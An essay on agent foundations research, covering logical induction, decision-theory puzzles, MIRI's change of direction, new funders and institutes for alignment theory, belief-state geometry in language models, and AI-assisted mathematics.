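Emmy cannot work out everything that follows from what she knows, and ordinary probability theory makes no allowance for this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this part of her situation. It gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give it a probability of 10%.

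Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, define four things:

- A deductive process is a program that proves theorems and adds them to a growing list, day by day.
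- A market is a computable series of prices for statements in a formal language, with a new set of prices each day.
- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the day's prices. It must be efficient, which means that the time needed to compute its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

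A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. The main theorem is that a computer program can produce one for any deductive process. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the definition requires traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change.

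Many good properties follow from this one requirement. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 20 cents per share each time. The trader's profits would have no limit, which the definition rules out, so every price must eventually settle.

By a similar argument, if an efficient program lists one provable statement a day, the market eventually prices each new statement close to a dollar, even if proving it would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A logical inductor can also handle statements about itself. If a statement says that its own price today is below 50 cents, any confident price would be wrong, and the price approaches 50 cents.

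Logicians supplied the formal language, the notion of proof, and Haim Gaifman's 1964 definition of consistent probabilities for logical statements. The requirement comes from an older argument about betting. In works published in 1931 and 1937, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended probability theory by showing that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But a bookmaker can arrange such bets merely by knowing a theorem the other person doesn't. The philosopher Ian Hacking called for a weaker standard in 1967, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time. Their method uses a betting market similar to one that computer scientists had used in a learning algorithm in 2012.

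Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a method. They designed their method to have two of these, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and ten more followed from those two. No method can have all 17 because some conflict.

The logical induction algorithm is far too inefficient to use. Its guarantees concern what happens eventually, and nobody can compute in general how long that will take. It has no way to decide which statements are worth thinking about. It also does not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow from something false, such as an action that the agent will not take. Logical induction therefore gives Emmy a way to form beliefs about mathematics, but not a way to choose the ten-dollar note.

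### The possible parent disciplines

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950 that probability theory cannot handle uncertainty about logic. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists proposed partial answers over the following decades, but no discipline made the problem its main concern. Much the same is true of the other questions in agent foundations.

| Discipline | What it offers | What it leaves aside |
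|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Rules for choosing the action with the best expected result | How an agent that can predict its own choice should judge the alternatives |
| Mathematical logic | Exact results about proof and self-reference | How strongly to believe a statement that nobody has proved or refuted |
| Game theory | Models of agents who predict one another | How such agents could learn what to expect, with limited computing power |
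| Theoretical computer science | Limits on what programs can compute, and how fast | What makes a program an agent with goals |
| Learning theory | Guarantees about how well a learner will predict | How to act well when every available model of the world is wrong |
| Control theory | Ways to keep a system stable through feedback | How a controller should reason about changing itself or its own goals |
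| Philosophy | Analysis of rationality, knowledge and choice | Procedures that a computer could follow |

A card game from Demski and Garrabrant illustrates the trouble with decision theory. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she hides every card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents each time. Always hiding is the better policy, but once she has drawn a low card, she loses less by showing it.

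Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice follows the policy she would have chosen before seeing the card. This solves the card game, but it requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation she might face. An agent much smaller than its world cannot do that, so this improvement to decision theory raises a problem about learning.

Learning theorists have a strong result about agents who start with a list of hypotheses and shift their trust towards those that predict well. If $\pi(h)$ is the learner's initial trust in hypothesis $h$, then

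$$\text{learner's total loss} - \text{loss from using } h \text{ alone} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

with the loss measured in bits. A hypothesis that starts with one-eighth of the learner's trust can therefore beat the learner by at most 3 bits in total, however long they go on predicting. This holds even if every hypothesis is false. But in that case the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and the result covers only predictions. The proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true world is on its list.

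In game theory, the same difficulty appears as a paradox. Two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other and win. In the standard solution, a Nash equilibrium, each plays every move a third of the time. This removes the contradiction, but only by assuming the players already know what to expect. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a very general way for agents to learn about one another using oracles, which are imaginary machines from the theory of computation, but their agents need unlimited computing power.

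Theoretical computer science may be the closest model for the field as a whole. Alex Altair (2025) points out in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* that once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could prove a great deal about it without experimenting on particular machines. He hopes for an equally useful definition of agency. However, the theory of computation applies to every program, whether or not the program has goals.

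Control theory comes closer to describing goals. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating to keep a room near a set point. Engineers can prove that far more complicated controllers will keep a system within safe limits, but they usually choose the goal themselves and treat the controller as separate from the system. One reader of Altair's essay suggested defining agents as systems that keep their internal state within a viable range despite disturbances. That condition alone covers all living things, so the reader added that an agent must also represent arbitrary goals and be able to act on them. How a system does that is much of what researchers in agent foundations want to know.

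Philosophers have contributed many of the puzzles in agent foundations. Robert Nozick introduced a famous one in 1969 about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice, and others have written for decades about reasoning from impossible assumptions. A philosopher can stop at an argument about which choice is rational, but researchers in agent foundations also have to ask what algorithm would arrive at that choice.

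Agent foundations therefore has several mature parent disciplines, and logical induction shows how much it can take from them. But a parent discipline also supplies advisers, reviewers and jobs. A logician could check the proofs in *Logical Induction*, and an expert on prediction markets could judge the trading framework, but neither would normally hire someone to work out how an agent should reason about itself. All five authors gave MIRI as their affiliation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, supported the work with a grant.

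Some agent foundations researchers can find a place in universities, usually by working on a part of the subject that an existing discipline recognises. Hutter developed AIXI as an academic, and Cole Wyeth, who works on related questions and joined the discussion of Altair's essay, thinks people would probably place him in academic mathematics.

### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI, Soares's institute, did more than any university department to support work on these questions. By its own account, from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities concerned with clear thinking and threats to human survival. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations and to helping alignment research get started elsewhere. Between 2017 and 2020 its main focus moved to research that involved much more engineering.

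In 2024 MIRI made communications and policy its priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. According to a later MIRI update, the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. In December MIRI (2024) was still supporting some alignment research but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

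In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that in August he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. Discussions about his team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and after that he was applying for grants and jobs. His speciality had very few other employers, whereas a machine learning researcher who loses a safety job can look for ordinary work in the same discipline.

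MIRI changed direction because it thought time was running out, so the team's closure is little evidence about the quality of its research. One MIRI employee later gave the personal opinion that the team had been a "slam dunk" at the time and had produced ideas that became foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but praise from a colleague during a fundraiser is not strong evidence either.

Work on agent foundations continued after the team ended. Excluding MIRI's ten people, McAleese's 2025 list has only eight at organisations devoted to agent foundations, but a count by organisation misses people who work alone. In August 2025 Altair named Garrabrant, Demski, John Wentworth, Richard Ngo and Turner when describing the range of current work, and wrote that agent foundations was not yet a cohesive field.

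### Why the field has stayed small

Missing infrastructure is the most hopeful explanation, because people can build infrastructure. In the 2023 discussion *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott took the value of the work for granted and asked how the field could grow. MacDermott argued that people had spent too little time on a mathematical theory of agency to have much evidence that it was impossible. He thought many academics in subjects such as information theory and complexity science might have something to contribute but did not know that their subjects were connected to agent foundations. He knew of no good introduction they could use to justify a project to a university. Many younger people had read a lot about alignment but had no mentor.

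MIRI's history is some evidence against this explanation, because the institute paid people to do the work for about a decade and the field stayed tiny. But one small employer is a poor substitute for a discipline with hundreds of departments, and MIRI focused mainly on other work for part of that time. The people it employed still produced at least one substantial theorem, so a small amount of infrastructure was useful.

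Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that money alone would attract academics. They have spent years acquiring particular skills, he said, and will take up a problem only if it looks interesting, tractable and suited to the methods they already have. It is hard to show them such a problem if researchers cannot yet say exactly what the problem is. This suggests a second explanation, that the concepts are not ready to support a discipline.

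People in the field often describe it this way. *Deconfusion*, an entry in Dovetail's wiki, reports that researchers have strong intuitions that certain mathematical objects should exist but are still too confused to define them. According to *My research agenda in agent foundations*, confusion is normal in a field where people do not yet understand the basic objects of study. Altair likewise wants to understand something real through mathematics but is not sure which mathematical objects to use. A university hiring in such a field would have trouble deciding who was good at it. If this explanation is right, generous funding might still help, but slowly and unpredictably, as in the war on cancer.

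Some of the concepts are already precise. Expected utility theory, in which an agent picks the action with the best average result, is both precise and widely shared. One could see the five-and-ten problem as an anomaly in that theory, as Mercury's orbit was in Newton's. In Kuhn's terms, agent foundations would then be a search for a replacement paradigm rather than a first one. Garrabrant and colleagues also stated the problem of logical uncertainty precisely enough to prove theorems about it. The confusion seems worst over what it means to choose an action or keep a goal.

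The least flattering explanation is that the approach is mistaken. Altair writes that he finds it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist. An anonymous commenter on *Agent foundations*, who does not work on AI safety, criticizes this view, arguing that people remember the rare pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that never did. Only regular contact with evidence can separate the two. Researchers can already study people and language models, and a theory of agency that doesn't apply to either is unlikely to apply to the first dangerous AI system, which may be just as messy.

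Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant work such as training neural networks, and that he constantly checks whether his assumptions match reality. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, but after more than three years he did not have one and would not be surprised if it took a few more years. Another reader, Nate Showell, asked for testable predictions and compared the field to string theory, a branch of physics that critics call untestable.

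A commenter called aysja listed historical ideas that came largely from thought or mathematics, including Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. The critic answered that these ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested them, and claimed that theorists who ignore experiments have always failed. That claim is too strong, because Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without needing experiments. Two other readers doubted Altair's statement that Turing had wanted to build better computers. One had the impression that Turing's practical work on machines grew out of his theory. The other remembered from a biography that he was solving a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. If so, Turing had an exact question from a mature discipline, which Altair lacks.

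Altair's comparison with nuclear physicists supports the critic's case more than his own. The physicists got the first chain reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try, but they had decades of experiments behind them and had measured the constants they needed.

The critic's argument also has weak points. It relies partly on Richard Ngo's old argument that intelligence may be more like the subject matter of sociology, where simple equations rarely work, than like the motion of planets. Ngo replied in the same discussion that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Altair's three years are also a short time to expect a new theory, and a correct approach can look much like a mistaken one early on.

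Some of this theory can already be compared with working systems. Wyeth predicted that language models would be fairly good, without special training, at a task related to AIXI's method of prediction, and reported that they apparently were, though he called the connection very loose. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which was to build a small market of simple, fast traders for one limited area of reasoning and see whether it learns to respect logical patterns in practice. A failure would suggest that their theorem is a poor guide to building reasoners that people can run, though it would not refute the theorem.

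## Ways agent foundations could acquire infrastructure

Safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences increased about 83-fold between 2019 and 2025, and most of the researchers who wrote them could use skills they already had. That growth is a poor basis for planning agent foundations, because few people could start working in that field within a month, however well a donor paid them.

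A toy model shows how a shortage of people limits what money can do. Suppose that 20 people can supervise newcomers to a field, that each takes on one newcomer a year, and that half the newcomers stay and become supervisors three years later. If $M_t$ is the number of supervisors in year $t$, then

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + 0.5\,M_{t-3}$$

The number of supervisors eventually grows by about 30% a year, doubling every two years and eight months. At that rate, going from 20 supervisors to 320 takes nearly 11 years. A donor who pays enough that everyone stays can cut the doubling time to about 22 months, but no further unless each supervisor takes on more people. Hiring people who need little training works much better, and machine learning had thousands of them.

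Alignment theory recently received a large grant, which has made its shortage of experienced researchers a practical problem. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus, a non-profit that applies pure mathematics to neural networks, founded an organisation called Resolution. Within weeks it had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose head called it the funder's biggest yet in technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of this depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers is one reason safety funding is hard to spend, and that their own recruiting may worsen the shortage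 for others.

Resolution lists agent foundations as one of many subjects that interest it, and its first divisions will cover only some of them. But it is looking for much the same kind of person.

Agent foundations could make up for its shortage of infrastructure by using machine learning's models, drawing on theorists from other disciplines, using AI to do mathematics, or training its own people, which would be slower. Groups are already trying all four.

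### Connecting theory to trained models

A theorist who can derive a prediction about language models can use almost all of machine learning's infrastructure, including open models, software and conferences, but few have done so. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals were still disconnected from practical work.

The best example of a connection comes from researchers associated with Simplex, a small research organisation. They used computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. An online post introducing their result explains the idea with a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, in an endless cycle. The machine has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle.

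An observer who knows how the machine works but starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of one-third. If she sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, because the fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random digit does so only half the time. She now gives a probability of two-thirds to the random digit coming next and one-third to the 0. If she then sees another 1, it must have been the random digit, and from then on she always knows the state.

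In general, she updates her probabilities by the rule

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of probabilities she gives to the hidden states before seeing the symbol $x$, and $\eta'$ is the row afterwards. Each entry of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the chance that a machine in one state prints $x$ and moves to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call such a row a belief state.

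A belief state can contain more than the observer needs to predict the next symbol. When she starts, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after she sees 0 and then 1, because she knows the random digit is next. But in the second case she also knows the digit after that will be 0.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a language model would keep this extra information, even though developers train it to predict the next symbol. They also predicted what the information would look like. A process called Mess3 has three hidden states, so an observer's beliefs about the current state are three probabilities that add up to 1. These define a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller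 and smaller scales.

They trained a small transformer on the symbols that Mess3 produces, without giving it any information about the hidden states. For each input, they recorded the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of these activations that best matched the correct beliefs, and the projection showed the fractal.

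A regression can sometimes find a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal was missing early in training and became sharper as the model learned. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so they no longer matched their inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

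Mess3's belief states and next-symbol probabilities contain the same information, so it could not show that the model kept more than it needed to predict the next symbol. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a process that generates two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the model's internal states matched distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

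Those models were tiny and had seen only one artificial process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden process, such as "F Q V F Q", with no further training. The 40 processes came from four families, three of which the researchers had designed themselves, so the models had probably never seen those three before. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, a linear regression could recover the correct beliefs from the activations, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

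These figures somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because a few probabilities are easy to read out of the 4,096 activations that a model such as Qwen has at each layer. The $R^2$ was often surprisingly high even for sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. For most of the processes, though, the $R^2$ was higher for genuine sequences, by roughly the amount the theory predicted.

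Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs directly. Over the last ten letters, they replaced the part of the activations that represented the current belief with one that represented a different belief. The models then predicted the next letter roughly as if the new belief were correct, sometimes as accurately as an unaltered model does with its own belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. It is still unclear whether the information beyond what is needed to predict the next letter affects what the models do later.

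Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) criticises earlier work for relying on artificial symbols, and describes training a small transformer on realistic text with one known hidden variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports finding 13 groups of features with roughly the right shape in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text. Only a few passed further tests, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

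This is the kind of testable prediction about existing systems that critics of agent foundations have asked for. The researchers also borrowed a great deal. Their theory came from physics and their models from technology companies. The 2026 paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of its lead authors was at MATS, and the project received money from Coefficient Giving and the British government.

But the result is about beliefs, and an agent also has goals and makes choices. The observer in the theory is outside the machine she predicts, so she is much more like Alexei with his video game than like Emmy, who is part of her world. Language models make prediction easy to measure, so researchers who depend on them will be drawn towards questions about prediction.

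Some work gets closer to goals. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues proved that certain agents, trained on a wide enough range of rewards, must contain an accurate model of how their world responds to actions, and devised a method for extracting it. These agents learn only how valuable each action is, and researchers had usually assumed that such agents had no model of the world. A fellow at Dovetail, the agent foundations group, has extended a related theorem to agents that can see only part of their surroundings, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*.

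Timaeus used a different theory. In a neural network, many settings of the parameters produce exactly the same behaviour, which breaks the standard mathematics of statistical learning. Singular learning theory repairs it. An ideal learner with $n$ training examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the solution's average error and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while another has an error of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The learner should prefer the simpler one until it has seen about 43,000 examples, then switch abruptly to the more accurate one. If real training behaves similarly, researchers could look for the moments when a model's way of solving a problem changes. Real training is not ideal learning, however, so they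 have to check this by experiment.

Established mathematicians recognise the subject. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute hosted talks on the learning coefficient in November 2025, along with talks on interpretability and on the oracles that agent foundations researchers use to model agents who predict one another. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on the subject. But he and the other founders of Resolution accept that developers might learn from the theory when to intervene in training without learning what behaviour to aim for.

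### Paying established theorists

AISI's Alignment Project pays people in established disciplines to work on alignment. It sorts its published problems by discipline, including complexity theory and game theory, so a theorist can look for one that suits her methods. This is sensible because scientists rarely move far from their previous work, even for a lot of money. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* gives a reason similar to one people give in agent foundations, that no single discipline can make enough progress alone.

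The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI also offers computing power and advice from its researchers.

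The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, study how rules and information affect what people do. They are using their grant to examine how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what changes if its designers make it forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose final result should follow a known probability distribution. With ordinary methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach.

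The number of applications suggests that many academics will consider alignment if someone offers money and a clear question, but it does not show how many applicants were new to the subject. The first grants are less than a year old, so there are few results to judge. One is the NeurIPS paper on belief states, but Simplex's researchers were already working on that problem.

AISI judged proposals partly on whether they were feasible and likely to lead to something practical. Those are reasonable criteria for public money, but they favour problems that somebody can already state clearly. A proposal to work out what it means for an agent to keep its goals while rewriting itself would probably do badly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been somewhat more open to this sort of work. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects, each with up to £500,000 in funding.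 One is about how to get a model to report what it knows, a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out in 2021.

ARC employs theorists directly. In November 2022 it received $1.25 million over two years from what is now Coefficient Giving, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. It works on "heuristic arguments", ways of estimating something from its structure when nobody can prove the answer and sampling would take too long. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 900 million uses. A million tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. But if the disaster requires two conditions that each occur once in 30,000 uses, testers will see each condition about 33 times. If the conditions are independent, multiplying their frequencies gives the frequency of the disaster. The hard part is finding out whether some mechanism in the model connects them.

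This research has led to precise conjectures in complexity theory, which Resolution's founders think other complexity theorists may be able to settle. Such conjectures are useful to a small field because a complexity theorist can work on one, publish the results in her usual journals and get credit for them without caring about AI safety. But she might prove something elegant that turns out not to matter for real models, and neither she nor her reviewers would have any reason to notice.

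Resolution's founders also say that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train frontier models. The founders include Timaeus's leaders, so this criticism covers their own work.

### Building separate institutions

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced two months later that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It will hold seminars and working groups like a university department, but will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman said in Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that the right ideas for a safe superintelligence do not exist yet, and that mathematicians are comfortable in that situation. The institute's first full research semester starts in January 2027.

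Theorists have been able to meet at the ILIAD conference since 2024. Participants propose and lead their own sessions, on subjects from singular learning theory to agent foundations. The organisers announced more than 100 researchers for the 2025 conference and planned for 150 to 200 in August 2026. A conference on agent foundations alone, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, had room for about 35. The field is large enough to hold good conferences but too small to supply many supervisors.

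Iliad, the organisation behind these conferences, has also started to train people. In 2026 it scheduled six introductory courses of three or four weeks, the first for people from mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. It also planned a series of research fellowships lasting about three months. It chooses applicants by its estimate of their mathematical strength (Iliad, 2026). It later added three more groups of fellows, partly because it had so many good applicants.

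Dovetail's experience suggests that three months is too short for a fellowship. Alex Altair received $60,000 to run one, which he describes in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. He received 14 applications and ended up with four fellows, whom he paid $25 an hour. In the first three months they worked about 1,000 hours in total for roughly $24,000, which is very cheap by the standards of AI research. They wrote four explanations of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers.

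Altair found that newcomers took about three months to learn enough to begin. He pointed out that in an experimental subfield, someone can form a hypothesis, train a small model and write up the result in that time, even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong. In agent foundations, a failed attempt at a definition usually leaves nothing to publish. He also partly blamed himself, because he had let all four fellows choose different projects and could not keep up with them.

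Dovetail later won a grant from ARIA for ten-week fellowships that could be extended to a year. The extension is probably the more important part. By April 2026, Dovetail was looking for strong mathematicians, with or without knowledge of AI safety, according to a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026).

Separate institutions can sustain work on questions that no university department or public funder would choose, but they also tend to reproduce their founders' interests. Altair turned down some applicants because their interests were too far from his own, and others because they were already too advanced for him to help. The second reason is understandable, but losing many experienced people this way would harm a field that needs them most. Altair thinks the community around LessWrong publishes too little in academic venues, which makes it harder for outsiders to find the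 work and correct it.

Fellows also need jobs afterwards. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders worry that this may hurt younger researchers. They suggest that somebody create positions like university postdocs, where people can pursue their own ideas for a few years. Without such positions, Iliad and Dovetail may train many people who then leave for machine learning. Abram Demski's search for work after MIRI suggests they might have to.

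### Using AI for mathematical work

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version from 25 November. Earlier that year AI also disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points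 can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution's founders call that result a dramatic example of AI's progress in mathematics.

Proving theorems is therefore no longer the obstacle it was for a field with few mathematicians. During his first fellowship, Altair tried to hire people to write Lean proofs of two theorems that matter to agent foundations. One was the good regulator theorem, which concerns when a system that controls something must contain a model of it. Many people were interested, but he gave up because the work would have cost far more than it was worth. Current AI could probably do it for a small fraction of the price.

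Resolution is relying on this change. Its founders argue that theory makes it safer to automate research, because a false idea would have to pass both a proof and an experiment. They also plan to spend heavily on AI, though the companies that own the strongest models may not share them without strict security. Agent foundations would then depend on the same few companies as the rest of AI safety.

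The Riemann hypothesis and Erdős's conjecture were good targets partly because mathematicians had long agreed on their exact statements. Agent foundations mostly lacks such statements, as Dovetail admits in *Deconfusion*, and Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They say that current AI lacks the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove.

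Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, but it cannot judge whether the definitions describe anything worth studying. For example, Lean would accept the agent's proof that it should take five dollars instead of ten, because every step is valid. The mistake is in how the theorist has defined "what would happen if I took the ten".

Even mathematicians who work with settled definitions are running short of expert judgement. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help them cope with AI. The money, some of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's own collection held 719 manuscripts at the time. A small field such as agent foundations could easily receive more theorems than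 its members can read, many of them about definitions that were not worth adopting.

There does not yet seem to be a well-known case of AI proposing a definition that agent foundations researchers then used. But work on definitions also depends on proofs, because researchers often judge a definition by what they can prove from it. The field's best example is logical induction, whose definition was convincing largely because so many desirable properties followed from it.

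AI could make that kind of test take much less work. A researcher could write down ten candidate definitions of what it means for an agent to have a goal, and list what any good definition should imply, such as that a thermostat has a simpler goal than a chess program and that a rock has no goal. AI could then try to prove or refute each item for each candidate, and search for strange cases that a definition wrongly includes. With this help, a researcher could perhaps find out in an afternoon that a definition fails, when it might take a year working alone.

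She would still have to write the list of requirements. If she left out something important, such as what should happen when an agent can rewrite its own goals, AI might find a definition that passes every test but is useless for the systems she is worried about. Researchers who rely on AI will also be tempted to drop requirements they can't state exactly, which in agent foundations may be the ones that matter most.
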